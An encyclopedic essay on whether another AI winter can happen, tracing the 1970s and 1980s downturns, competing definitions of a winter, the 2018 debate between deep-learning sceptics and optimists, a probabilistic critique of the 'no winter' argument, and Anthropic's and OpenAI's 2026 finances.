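# Can there be another AI winter? The claim that there cannot, and its critics

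## What an AI winter is and how the earlier ones happened

An AI winter is a period of years in which funding for artificial intelligence (AI) becomes scarce and people lose interest in the field. Garvey (2018), in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats*, describes it in the usual way as "a period of decline, pessimism, and low funding". Most histories count two. The first ran from about 1974 to 1980. The second began in the late 1980s, but histories differ by more than a decade on when it ended. Both followed booms in which researchers had made big promises.

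The present boom began around 2012 and is far larger than either earlier boom. Since about 2018, many researchers, executives and investors have argued that it can't end in a winter, because AI now earns money, has a huge number of users and keeps improving. Critics answer that customers pay much less than the industry spends, and that the technology has limits. The argument depends a good deal on what went wrong last time and on how one defines a winter.

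### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" became known through *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, opened the panel by describing a worst case five years ahead. The Strategic Computing Initiative, a big US military programme, would collapse because its autonomous vehicles didn't work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government effort to build intelligent computers, would fail. Every start-up would fail too, and large companies would lose interest. Nobody would be able to get money for anything connected with AI, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people called this condition the "AI Winter", a play on the nuclear winter that scientists were then debating. He thought neither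 this scenario "nor even a milder version of it" was likely.

The printed transcript of the panel does not contain the chain reaction that popular accounts attribute to it, in which pessimism spreads from researchers to the press, frightened funders cut their budgets, and serious research ends. Roger Schank, another Yale researcher, gave the gloomiest talk, but he called the press "completely and utterly irrelevant" and feared big business instead. Schlumberger, Xerox, Exxon and others were setting up AI groups, but there were nowhere near enough trained people to fill them, so many of the recruits had done little more than read a book on the subject. Schank expected these groups to disappoint their employers. Company presidents would then complain to people "at the Secretary of Defense level", and the government would lose faith too. He allowed that the technology might work in the end,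 but thought that taking longer than customers expected would be enough to cause this loss of faith.

Two of the other speakers gave reasons why no winter would come. One of them, Ron Ohlander, worked for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which paid for much of American AI. He expected plenty of failures and a shakeout among the young companies, but also enough successes to hold people's interest, with government funding steady or rising. When someone in the audience reminded him that DARPA had backed speech-understanding research in the early 1970s and then dropped it, Ohlander put the chances of that happening again at "nil".

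John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (a different McDermott), who had built the best-known commercial AI system of the day, doubted that disappointed customers would abandon AI. He said they might overrate what it could do, underrate the training its builders needed, expect every project to succeed, or expect a finished system never to make mistakes. In each case, he thought, they would become better informed and keep paying as long as a reasonable share of the systems helped. An audience member from one of America's fifty largest companies added that steady business demand "will flatten your boom and bust cycle".

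This is already most of the modern case against a winter, but the evidence for it was weak. When another questioner asked for expert systems in successful use other than McDermott's own, he named several, then admitted that he didn't know how the companies were using them.

### The 1970s, and whether they were a winter

The speech-research cut belongs to what most histories call the first AI winter. Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, sets out the conventional story in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023), mainly to argue against it. The story covers both Britain and the United States. In Britain, the Science Research Council commissioned a review of the field from Sir James Lighthill, an applied mathematician. His 1973 report found that AI had nowhere produced "the major impact that was then promised", and British support for AI then shrank. *NLP Meets the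 World* (Wilson, 2025) cites Lighthill's verdict as a warning to today's researchers.

For a decade, the US Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) had given generous funding to a few laboratories, especially those at MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or fixed deliverables. By some reports, it spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined. In 1973 Congress, worried during the Vietnam years about military influence over universities, barred the agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. ARPA became DARPA, with "Defense" added to its name, and began attaching conditions to its funding.

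Haigh accepts most of these facts but denies that they add up to a winter. He looked for signs that the field had shrunk and found that it had grown. SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969. By the middle of 1978, after the supposedly darkest five years, it had 3,500, or one in every eleven ACM members, while the ACM as a whole had grown by less than half in nine years. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s. The council wanted Lighthill's report as grounds for withdrawing money from one controversial laboratory in Edinburgh, and Haigh thinks it unclear how, or even whether, the report set off a wider collapse.

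Membership of a society is a weak proxy for research funding, because a student could join SIGART just for its bulletin. But Haigh's figures and the conventional story can both be true. The cuts fell hardest on a few famous laboratories, whose researchers later gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their experience came to be seen as the whole field's. Meanwhile, AI was spreading to many ordinary universities that had never had ARPA contracts. Grants to the leading laboratories fell in the 1970s while the number of researchers grew rapidly. Whether the decade counts as a winter therefore depends on the measure, which is best chosen before looking at the data.

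Haigh also explains why AI was so vulnerable to changes of mind at government agencies. The research was concentrated in a few places and needed expensive computers. Perhaps most important, it had produced nothing with clear commercial potential, so there was no one else to pay for it. This explanation suggests that AI needed customers, which it gained in the 1980s.

### A boom with paying customers

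The product was the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and applies them to new cases. People in the new job of knowledge engineer interviewed the specialist, drafted rules, ran them on test cases, and went back to ask about the mistakes. Early subjects included medical diagnosis and mineral exploration.

John McDermott's system, XCON (also known as R1), had a humbler task. The Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) sold minicomputers in many configurations, and XCON turned each customer's requirements into a set of parts that would work together. Its first release used 480 rules. Another of Haigh's columns, *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM, 2024), reports that almost every textbook and magazine article on expert systems explained that XCON had shortened delivery times by months, and that DEC boasted of saving more than $40 million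 a year with XCON and a related system.

Sources report that sum differently. *A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) describes it as $40 million in added revenue over nearly four years, while popular accounts often give $40 million in savings over six years. The annual figure was a company's claim about its own project, and none of these figures was audited. Still, nobody seems to dispute that XCON did useful work for a large company that valued it.

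Other firms wanted the same. Estimates typically put commercial investment in AI at about $1 billion for 1985 alone, according to Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026), which compares the expert-systems boom with the current one. IBM, Texas Instruments, General Electric and General Motors built systems for their own use. Start-ups such as Teknowledge and IntelliCorp sold consulting and "shells", which were expert systems without the knowledge, for customers to fill in. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Incorporated sold Lisp machines, expensive workstations with hardware designed for Lisp, the programming language most AI researchers used.

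Public money also came back. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, campaigned to present Japan's Fifth Generation project as a threat to American industry. DARPA started its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983, and Britain and the European Community launched programmes of their own. So when the second winter began, the field had deployed products, corporate buyers and support from several governments.

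### How it collapsed

The market for Lisp machines collapsed first, in about 1987. Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose workstations to a much larger market, and the specialised machines could not keep up on cost or performance. The collapse ruined the hardware companies, though the AI software itself was not at fault and ran perfectly well on the cheaper computers. Symbolics filed for bankruptcy protection in 1993, and its assets sold two years later for about $535,000, according to *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a statistical study of seventy years of AI investment by the Chinese business site Huxiu.

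Expert systems also had deeper problems. A shell cost little compared with the knowledge that had to go into it, and buyers wanted finished systems for their own line of business. The systems were brittle, meaning that their answers became unreliable near the edge of what the rules covered. They could not learn, so someone had to rewrite the rules whenever the world changed. They were meant to replace experts, but buyers had to hire AI specialists, who were scarce and expensive, to maintain them. Haigh reports in Communications of the ACM that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its internal expert systems, and few other companies could afford anything similar.

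Senator adds that even if the programs had worked flawlessly, they would often have handled only a small part of a professional's job. Diagnosis takes up little of a doctor's working day, so a perfect diagnostic program would save the doctor little time.

Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which came to market at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas of doubtful practicality, led to impressive prototypes in university and industrial laboratories, and reached customers through start-ups with academic founders. Every large company came to rely on databases, and they made Oracle one of the most successful businesses in the world. An investor in 1985 could not have told from early sales which of the two would last. Haigh attributes the difference to whether an ordinary company could build up the skills to use the product.

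Governments withdrew at about the same time. DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987, and its leadership moved the money towards high-performance computing, while general budget cuts added to the pressure. The AI researcher James Hendler, whose account Wilson summarises, instead blamed American cuts in the 1970s, which took five to ten years to be felt because projects with approved budgets ran to their end. He also blamed cheap hardware, and AI researchers who "disowned" expert systems just when industry was having some success with them. The fate of the Lisp machines is consistent with his point about cheap hardware, but the delayed cuts are harder to believe in as a main cause, since so much new government money arrived from 1983 onwards.

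The most-quoted sign of the collapse is the fall in attendance at the AAAI conference. Huxiu reports a drop of 74 per cent, from 5,334 people in 1986 to 1,379 in 1993, but cites no source. The second number is hard to trace to any primary record, so both are better treated as approximate. Attendance did fall, however. Haigh reports in *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) that combined attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, fell sharply and reached its lowest point only around 1999. Some of the people who stopped attending were probably never researchers, since these meetings had begun to resemble trade shows by the mid-1980s.

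Haigh judges that by the end of the decade Drew McDermott's unlikely scenario "was taking place just as described", which is a little strong. Investors did stop backing AI start-ups, sales slumped, and people renamed their projects. But not every start-up failed. Carnegie Group, founded by John McDermott, lasted until a British firm bought it in 1998. Universities went on teaching AI, and Haigh found no evidence that established professors left the field in large numbers, although grants became scarce, which hurt graduate students and postdocs. Companies kept some of their rule-based programs and called them "business logic". In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

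All this happened to an industry with working products and paying customers, so revenue can't by itself rule out a winter. It is less certain what else the precedent shows. Many of the customers in 1985 were experimenting, and so few systems were proven that a member of the 1984 audience could ask, with some reason, whether there was more than one. A technology that far more people relied on might hold up better, as databases did.

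### What counts as a winter

People in the dispute use the term "AI winter" in at least four ways. Some forecasters define it as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI from its earlier peak. Anyone with the figures can check this definition, but one terrible year would satisfy it even if investment recovered immediately afterwards. It also ignores how high the peak was. Huxiu, using Stanford University's AI Index, puts global private investment in AI at $344.7 billion in 2025. Half of that, about $172 billion, is still more than investors put into AI in 2021, a year that many people took for the top of a bubble.

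Others count a period as a winter only if funding and staff fall together for several years. Senator lists symptoms that fit: research money dries up, companies stop investing and close their pilots (limited trials of a system before general use), and applicants avoid the word AI in their proposals. The late 1980s clearly meet this definition, but Haigh's membership figures suggest that the 1970s do not, because people kept joining. Huxiu's study likewise recognises only one true winter, when money and people left at the same time.

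Defining a winter as a halt in research progress would rule out the earlier winters, because research advanced during them. Research can go well while funding goes badly, and presumably the reverse can happen too. Judea Pearl published his book on probabilistic reasoning, which gave much of AI a new foundation, in 1988. By about 1992 statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in the processing of human language, and in 1996 a neural network from Bell Labs went into commercial machines that read cheques. Toosi and colleagues note that many groups returned during these years to backpropagation, the method by which today's neural networks learn. Haigh suggests that the loss of faith in the old approaches made room for new ones.

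In the loosest sense, an AI winter is a loss of public and investor interest, whatever happens to budgets or laboratories. In the book data that Haigh uses, mentions of artificial intelligence fell steeply in the 1990s, and by 2010 they were at less than a third of their peak and still falling. A winter in this sense lasted about twenty years. Yet for the second half of that period, Google, Amazon and Facebook were making money from search and recommendation systems they built on techniques from AI research, which mostly went by other names.

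Whether a period counts as an AI winter depends on the definition. According to the AI Index figures that Huxiu uses, global private investment in AI fell two years running between 2021 and 2023, by 28 per cent in all. That is too small a fall to meet the fifty-per-cent threshold, but it would count as a winter if consecutive years of falling investment were enough. That winter would have included the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and the public excitement that followed, and hardly anyone remembers those years as a winter. The ordinary meaning, and the one closest to what Drew McDermott described in 1984, is a fall in both funding and interest that lasts for years.

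### Winters and market corrections

A winter in that sense is different from a market correction, which is a fall in the share prices of AI companies. Share prices can drop by a third in a few weeks when investors' mood changes, while research budgets, construction contracts and hiring plans take much longer to change. Huxiu reports that in the autumn of 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia lost 46 per cent of its market value in seven weeks. In the same season Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, still raised $81.3 billion from investors in the largest public share offering on record.

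A correction may or may not be followed by a winter. Senator distinguishes three endings for a boom. In disillusionment, expectations fail and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In what he calls realism, the boom deflates slowly until people know what the technology is good for and use it for that. In "explosion", the technology meets or exceeds expectations. His example is the internet, whose companies crashed severely after the hype of the late 1990s.

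Whether falling share prices would cut off AI funding depends on who is paying for what. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on assets that last for years, which in AI means mainly chips and data centres. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models and are among the heaviest users of that equipment. The labs usually describe their sales as annualised revenue, or run rate, which is the latest month's or quarter's revenue multiplied up to a full year. A lab that took in $1 billion last month therefore has an annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if it has existed for less than a year or is about to lose many of its customers.

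## The argument that no winter can come, and its premises

The modern claim that no AI winter can come took shape in 2018, partly as a reply to people who thought one was starting. The debate was about deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large sets of examples. Since 2012 it had transformed image and speech recognition, and companies had spent billions of dollars competing to hire people who understood it. By 2018 some researchers thought the method was nearing its limits.

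### The sceptics

In *Deep Learning*, published in January 2018, Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten weaknesses of the method and suggested that it might be "approaching a wall". He complained that deep-learning systems needed thousands or millions of examples to learn what a person can pick up from one definition, and that what they learned was shallow. He cited an experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang on sixteen systems that answered questions about short passages of text. Inserting a distracting sentence into the passages cut average accuracy from 75 to 36 per cent. Marcus didn't expect deep learning to disappear, but he concluded that it would need other techniques to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI as flexible as a person.

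In *AI winter is well on its way*, published in May, Filip Piekniewski (2018) went further and argued that the decline had already begun. Part of his evidence for a change in mood was that Andrew Ng, one of the best-known promoters of deep learning, had gone from posting on Twitter 0.8 times a day in 2016 to under 0.3 in 2018. His technical argument was better. Image recognition had gained little from the latest large increases in computing power, and he thought more computing would bring little without at least ten times more data, which in practice only simulated games could supply. He compared a winter to a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to come at some point, though nobody can predict when.

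Piekniewski thought driverless cars had done the most damage to deep learning's reputation because they tested it in the real world. In March 2018 an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona. According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, Elon Musk of Tesla had promised a fully autonomous car for 2018, while General Motors was aiming for 2019 and Ford for 2021. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, calculated that a launch in the early 2020s would require safety-driver interventions to fall by more than 60 per cent every year. In some years they might fall by 20 per cent, and in others by less than 10.

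By January 2020, doubts among researchers interviewed for the BBC's *Researchers* were widespread but milder. Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau". Edward Grefenstette of Facebook granted that more data and computing power had produced impressive advances, but doubted that this would work for every problem. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought certain companies had overhyped AI because they had an interest in doing so. Still, billions of dollars were going into the field, and several researchers thought "winter" was the wrong word, including Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University, who preferred "AI autumn".

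Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, expected the cycle of springs and winters to continue, and blamed much of it on people's intuitions. Walking down a crowded pavement feels easy because we do it without thinking, so we underrate how hard it is to build a machine that can do it. People also treat every success on a narrow task as a step towards general intelligence. Mitchell quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who joked that this was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. On her account, such mistakes lead researchers and companies to promise too much, so a boom can end in disappointment even while the technology is making real progress.

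### The replies

Later in 2018, an essay on the technology site HackerNoon replied to Piekniewski. Its author worked at Talla, a start-up that sold AI to businesses, and thought there was less exciting research news because the work had moved from laboratories into products. The problems there were duller. Talla's engineers, for instance, had to train a question-answering model to give no answer when it had no good one. In 2016 none of the companies that Talla hoped to sell to had a budget for AI. In 2017 a few would pay for prototypes and pilots, and by 2018 the more adventurous had regular AI budgets. The author expected phases of invention and application to alternate, so a quiet spell in research didn't mean a winter. The author believed earlier winters had come because AI was hardly used outside the laboratory, but businesses did use expert systems in the 1980s.

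Martin Ford, a writer on automation, asked leading researchers about a new AI winter in interviews for his book *Architects of Intelligence* (2018). Ng said plainly that there would not be one. He argued that the technologies behind earlier booms had created far less value than people expected, whereas revenue from deep learning was growing strongly and large companies backed it because they could already see results. He did want people to lower their expectations of AGI, and said he saw no specific progress towards it.

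Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had set off the boom by winning a 2012 image-recognition contest, replied less directly. He told Ford that hype means making big promises and failing to keep them, and that some of the promises made about AI had already come true. Phones used it to recognise speech, and Google used it to translate. He thought an advertisement forecasting a $19.9 trillion industry might be hype, but said that an industry worth billions plainly existed. This answers the charge of hype but doesn't show that funding couldn't fall, and Hinton didn't tell Ford that it couldn't.

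In Dell's *AI Winter is Not Coming*, apparently from late 2018, Thomas Henson, an engineer at the computer maker, argued that no winter was coming. He gave three reasons: computing power kept getting cheaper, everyday transactions such as ordering a pizza produced more and more data, and free software such as Google's TensorFlow let any programmer use deep learning. He also recommended Dell hardware. His three reasons concern how easily people could build AI, not who would pay for it.

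*AI Winter Sets In*, published by DeepLearning.AI, a teaching company founded by Andrew Ng, was apparently one of a set of scary stories written for Halloween 2019. It described a winter that began with severe earnings shortfalls at major AI companies, after which the press and then the public turned hostile. It also gave reasons not to be very frightened. AI was "generating significant revenue", which made continued investment sustainable, and research relied less than ever on governments.

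The strongest version from a named writer is more recent. In *The end of the winters*, Carlos Fenollosa (2025), who blogs about science and computing, calls another winter "pretty much impossible". He thinks investors have overvalued AI companies and is prepared for a crash. But he argues that the earlier winters left researchers with mostly useless models, while today's models would remain useful for decades even if nobody improved them. If the money ran out, he expects researchers would work on making smaller models perform as well as large ones. He calls this worst case an "AI autumn" and believes he is coining the term, though Sharkey had used it five years earlier.

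### How the predictions turned out

The early pessimists were badly wrong about money. Piekniewski suspected that Google and Facebook were slowly losing interest in deep learning research. According to DeepLearning.AI, venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, 70 per cent more than the year before. Huxiu reports an AI Index figure of $344.7 billion for global private investment in AI in 2025. The two figures don't cover quite the same things, but that could hardly explain such a large difference.

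The technology also advanced well beyond what sceptics expected, and beyond what many enthusiasts expected. At the end of 2018 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told VentureBeat (2018) that AI systems could not efficiently carry knowledge from one domain to another. In the same article, Hinton said that relying on vast amounts of computation didn't appeal to him and that researchers needed better insights. He had told Ford that neural networks would take "quite a long time" to reason as well as people.

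Vast amounts of computation worked very well. Piekniewski was right that it would need far more data, but wrong about where the data could come from. As Hinton explained to Ford, a language model learns by predicting the next word of a text, so the text itself supplies the right answers and nobody has to label it. The internet contained an enormous quantity of text. In this respect Henson's point about data was better than Piekniewski's, though it had looked like a sales pitch. In 2021 Mitchell still listed conversational companions among the technologies that had proved harder than people expected, and ChatGPT appeared the following year. By late November 2026, David Cahn (2026) had reported in *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage* that AI could design chips and had become really good at hardware engineering. Cahn invests in young AI companies, so he has reason to be enthusiastic.

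Marcus's position has held up better than Piekniewski's because he made a narrower claim. He argued that deep learning alone would not produce AGI, and rising investment can't refute that. It also can't refute Mitchell, or Piekniewski's statement that a winter would come at some point, because neither gave a date. But Piekniewski added "perhaps sooner rather than later", and more than eight years have passed.

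Some of the optimists' reasons also failed. Henson wrote that driverless cars were "finally coming true". Mitchell lists promises for 2020, including a forecast of ten million self-driving cars on the road and Musk's assurance that Tesla would have over a million, and none of them came true. Driverless taxis did reach paying passengers in several cities, but later and within limited areas. Ng came fairly close when he told Ford that cars confined to mapped areas might arrive very soon, while cars that could drive anywhere might take decades. The HackerNoon author had high hopes for neuromorphic chips, which imitate the structure of the brain, but the boom ran mostly on graphics processors.

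Driverless cars give the optimists one good piece of evidence. Sceptics had named the public failure of these cars as a likely trigger for a winter. The cars missed their dates by years, but total investment in AI still grew because other uses of the technology attracted money. This suggests that a field with many applications can keep attracting investment even when a famous one disappoints.

### The argument in four premises

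Few of these writers set out a complete argument, but their reasons, together with some that others have added since, combine into one:

1. Customers pay enough for AI, and their payments are growing fast enough, to support the industry's spending.
2. So many people and businesses use AI that demand for it would survive a disappointment.
3. AI keeps becoming more capable as developers use more computing power and data, so it won't stall as earlier technologies did.
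4. The companies and investors who fund AI are too rich, too numerous or too afraid of their rivals to withdraw.

If all four are true, a long fall in funding and interest is very unlikely. Critics deny every one of them.

In *AI investment boom makes the 'AI bubble' argument look tired*, Gleb Tsipursky (2026) makes a recent version of the optimists' case on revenue. Writing in July, he pointed to Nvidia's record quarterly revenue of $81.6 billion as proof that demand for AI infrastructure is real. He was arguing against a bubble, not specifically against a winter, and he granted that the figure didn't justify every share price. But the people who buy Nvidia's chips are mostly building data centres, so its revenue is largely the AI industry's own capital expenditure. Critics see a large revenue gap, which is the difference between what the eventual users of those data centres pay and what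 they would have to pay to justify the expenditure. Some also point to circular financing, in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Cahn is enthusiastic about the technology, but he thinks capital expenditure has become unsustainable and highly circular, and that AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 because investors had realised this.

Fenollosa's argument rests on the premise that people will keep using AI. His critics can accept this and still expect a winter, because using a technology costs much less than developing the next version of it. Companies kept their rule-based programs after the 1980s boom ended, and the winter came anyway. In Fenollosa's own worst case, capital dries up and researchers make do with what they have. If that lasted for years, it would meet the funding half of the ordinary definition of a winter, even if he calls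 it something else. Critics also doubt that business demand is as firm as it looks, since managers can cancel a pilot project far more easily than a system their company depends on.

The premise about capability came into the argument gradually. Ng told Ford that he proposed a large neural-network project to Google because of a chart by his student Adam Coates, which showed deep learning improving with more data. Researchers later fitted scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and the computing power and data used to train it. Marcus and Grefenstette doubted that scale would be enough. Mitchell's explanation of the cycle suggests a different objection, which would hold even if scaling continued to work. People are disappointed when results fall short of their expectations, and expectations rise too. Shane Croucher (2026) writes in *The AI crash is what the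 revolution needs* that the European Central Bank cites forecasts that America's biggest technology firms could spend about $5.5 trillion in total by 2030. A model could be much better than today's and still not earn enough to repay spending on that scale.

An anonymous 2026 essay on the site Nullward makes the fullest case that funders will keep funding AI. In the 1980s, its author argues, a company could safely drop AI because its competitors were dropping it too. Now companies must continue, "not because they believe in it" but because any that pulled back would lose to those that carried on. Half-built data centres add to the pressure, since their owners will need to put them to use.

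This explains why no company wants to be the first to leave, but it explains much less well why the rest would stay if several left at once. On the author's own account, general retreat was also a stable outcome in the 1980s, and each company spends now because its rivals do. The argument also conflates the decision to use AI with the decision to invest in more of it. A bank may have to use AI because other banks do, but this doesn't oblige anyone to pay for training a new model. Likewise, the owner of a finished data centre can run existing models in it for years without ordering another data centre.

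Critics add that funders are less independent than they used to be. Croucher reports the European Central Bank's finding that free cash flow, the cash left after a company has paid for its operations and investments, turned negative in 2026 at most US hyperscalers. These companies increasingly borrow to cover the gap. A company that borrows to build data centres, instead of paying for them out of profits, cannot ignore nervous lenders.

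### Very unlikely and impossible

Even if the premises are true, they support a weaker conclusion than the one Fenollosa and the Nullward author draw. "Each factor individually makes winter unlikely," the latter writes. "Together, they make it impossible." Several obstacles together can make an event very unlikely, but the event remains possible unless at least one of them is certain to hold.

The argument that no winter can come depends partly on a narrow definition of winter, and is easier to defend if almost nothing qualifies as one. The Nullward essay requires large-scale regression and abandonment, and excludes corrections, plateaus and periods of slower progress. According to the essay, earlier winters met this standard, with funding down by more than 80 per cent for years and progress stopped, but it gives no source for these figures. Research continued through the second winter, so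 even that one might not count.

The claim that there will be no winter next year is also very different from the claim that there will never be another, and few people in the dispute say which they mean. Suppose the chance of a winter beginning is 5 per cent in any given year, independently of other years. A winter next year is then very unlikely, but the chance of one within ten years is about 40 per cent, and within fifty years it is above 90. Ng's "no" about the near future and Piekniewski's "almost certain" about the long run could therefore both be reasonable. For the same reason, the boom's survival since 2018 is modest evidence that there will never be another winter. Even if the yearly chance were 5 per cent, there would be about a two in three chance of eight years without one.

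### Whether the safeguards would fail together

The step from "each unlikely" to "together impossible" also depends on how the safeguards are related. An invented example makes this clear. Suppose that revenue, use, technical progress and committed funders each protect AI from a winter, that a winter comes only if all four fail, and that each has a 0.3 chance of failing over some period. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four happen is

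0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081,

or about 0.8 per cent. Most people would call that very unlikely.

Now suppose that a common shock, such as a financial crisis, has a 0.1 chance of occurring, and that if it does each safeguard's chance of failing rises to 0.8. To keep the average at 0.3, the chance of failure without the shock must be (0.3 − 0.1 × 0.8) ÷ 0.9, or about 0.244. The chance that all four fail is then

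0.1 × 0.8⁴ + 0.9 × 0.244⁴ ≈ 0.041 + 0.003 = 0.044,

or about 4.4 per cent. Each safeguard is exactly as reliable as before, yet a winter has become more than five times as likely, and nearly all of the risk comes from the shock. If the shock were bad enough to knock out all four for certain, with the average still at 0.3, the figure would be about 10 per cent.

The example favours the optimists by assuming that any single safeguard can prevent a winter. This may be unrealistic, since widespread use alone would hardly keep trillions of dollars of construction going if customers paid too little and lenders had left. If any two failures were enough to bring on a winter, its chance would be about 35 per cent even if the failures were fully independent.

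Critics have several reasons to think that the real safeguards could fail from the same causes. Progress through scaling costs money, so a withdrawal of funds would slow both the technology and the building of data centres. Slower progress would then give the remaining funders a reason to leave. Where financing is circular, some of the industry's revenue is money that investors gave to its customers, so revenue would fall if they invested less. Higher interest rates would hurt borrowers throughout the industry at once. All of the funders are also betting on roughly the same forecast of what AI will eventually earn, so one convincing piece of bad news could change many minds.

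Doubts about both performance and usefulness have ended funding for an AI technology before, on a small scale. Fortune (2025), in a September article on the earlier winters, describes a 1966 report by a committee that the US National Research Council had commissioned. The committee found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. The council, which had put $20 million into the work, then cut off all funding. An October article in Fortune (2025) reports that before a winter, research sometimes exposed the limits of a technique and real-world adoption sometimes failed, but most often both happened.

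The market falls of November 2026 offer a partial test of whether the safeguards fail together today, and so far they mostly haven't. The economist Dean Baker (2026) records in *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* that in the first week of the month CoreWeave, the largest of the neo-clouds (newer companies that rent out computing power for AI), lost 15.4 per cent of its value. The chipmaker Micron lost 22 per cent. Amazon rose by 7.9 per cent and Microsoft by 1.7 per cent. Among the hyperscalers only Oracle fell sharply, by 11.2 per cent, and Baker notes that it alone has no hugely profitable business outside AI.

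Two weeks later the losses were broader, and the Nasdaq, the American share index with the most technology companies, fell by 10 per cent in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020. Yet Croucher notes that Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than double the figure a year earlier. Institutional Investor's *The AI Trade Has Lost Its Mania* found that allocators, the people who decide where large funds put their money, had not given up on AI.

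This counts against the idea that any shock to AI shares would bring down everything else. But share prices react within hours, while a hyperscaler may take a year to change its construction plans, and a business may keep paying for AI until its contract ends. Three weeks is too short to tell whether the other safeguards withstood the shock or whether it has not reached them yet.

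## Revenue: whether customers' payments can support the spending

The first premise of the no-winter argument is that customers now pay enough to support the industry's spending. Unlike the grant-funded laboratories of the early 1970s, a company with customers has its own income. Suppose it takes in $10 billion a year and needs $6 billion to serve its customers and pay its staff. It could spend the other $4 billion on developing better models, even if bad news scared off new investors.

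Revenue therefore keeps AI spending from falling below some level, as long as customers pay more than it costs to serve them and keep paying after the bad news. The expert-systems companies of the 1980s also had paying customers, but their revenue ended up supporting very little spending. The best evidence on how much spending revenue can support today comes from the accounts of two frontier labs, Anthropic and OpenAI.

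### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic published detailed accounts in October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it added third-quarter figures, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) details. Revenue from July to September was $16.96 billion, about twelve times that of the same months in 2025. Most of it came from customers who pay by the token, a small chunk of text that a model reads or writes, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

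The figures below come from Rijo and from *Anthropic*, a profile by Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. Some of the first-quarter figures are calculated by subtraction. The operating result is revenue minus the costs of running the business, including training new models.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing and infrastructure | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | −$1.7 billion |
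| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | +$1.0 billion |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | −$0.6 billion |

Anthropic blames the third-quarter loss mainly on $5.0 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than power reserved years ahead, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that without the donation charge and payments to staff in shares, the company made a profit of 15 per cent of revenue, down from 19 per cent in the second quarter.

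The accounts also show much larger losses, including a net loss of $23.3 billion for the third quarter alone, but these are a poor measure of how the business is doing. Anthropic had raised money by selling notes that convert into shares. As the shares became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules count that increase as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion from investors and still had $131 billion of it.

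The more useful trend is Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing, which was about 40 cents in early 2025, according to Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO*. It rose to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, then fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, when the expensive short-term rentals began. That is still about four times as high as at the start of 2025. The spending includes computing for training as well as for serving customers.

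These are the accounts of a real business, and they support the optimists on the first condition for a floor. They give less support for the second, that customers will keep paying. Herrera and Kahn (2026) report in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, while Anthropic must pay for much of its computing whether it needs it or not. Sacra puts the bills due in the twelve months from October 2026 at $69.8 billion. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion of future purchases.

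Revenue has grown quickly partly because existing customers have bought more. Rijo puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900 per cent, which means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Since they could increase their spending so easily, they can also easily cut it.

### OpenAI's stall

OpenAI is still a private company, so its figures mostly reach the public through leaks. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. The accounts showed revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

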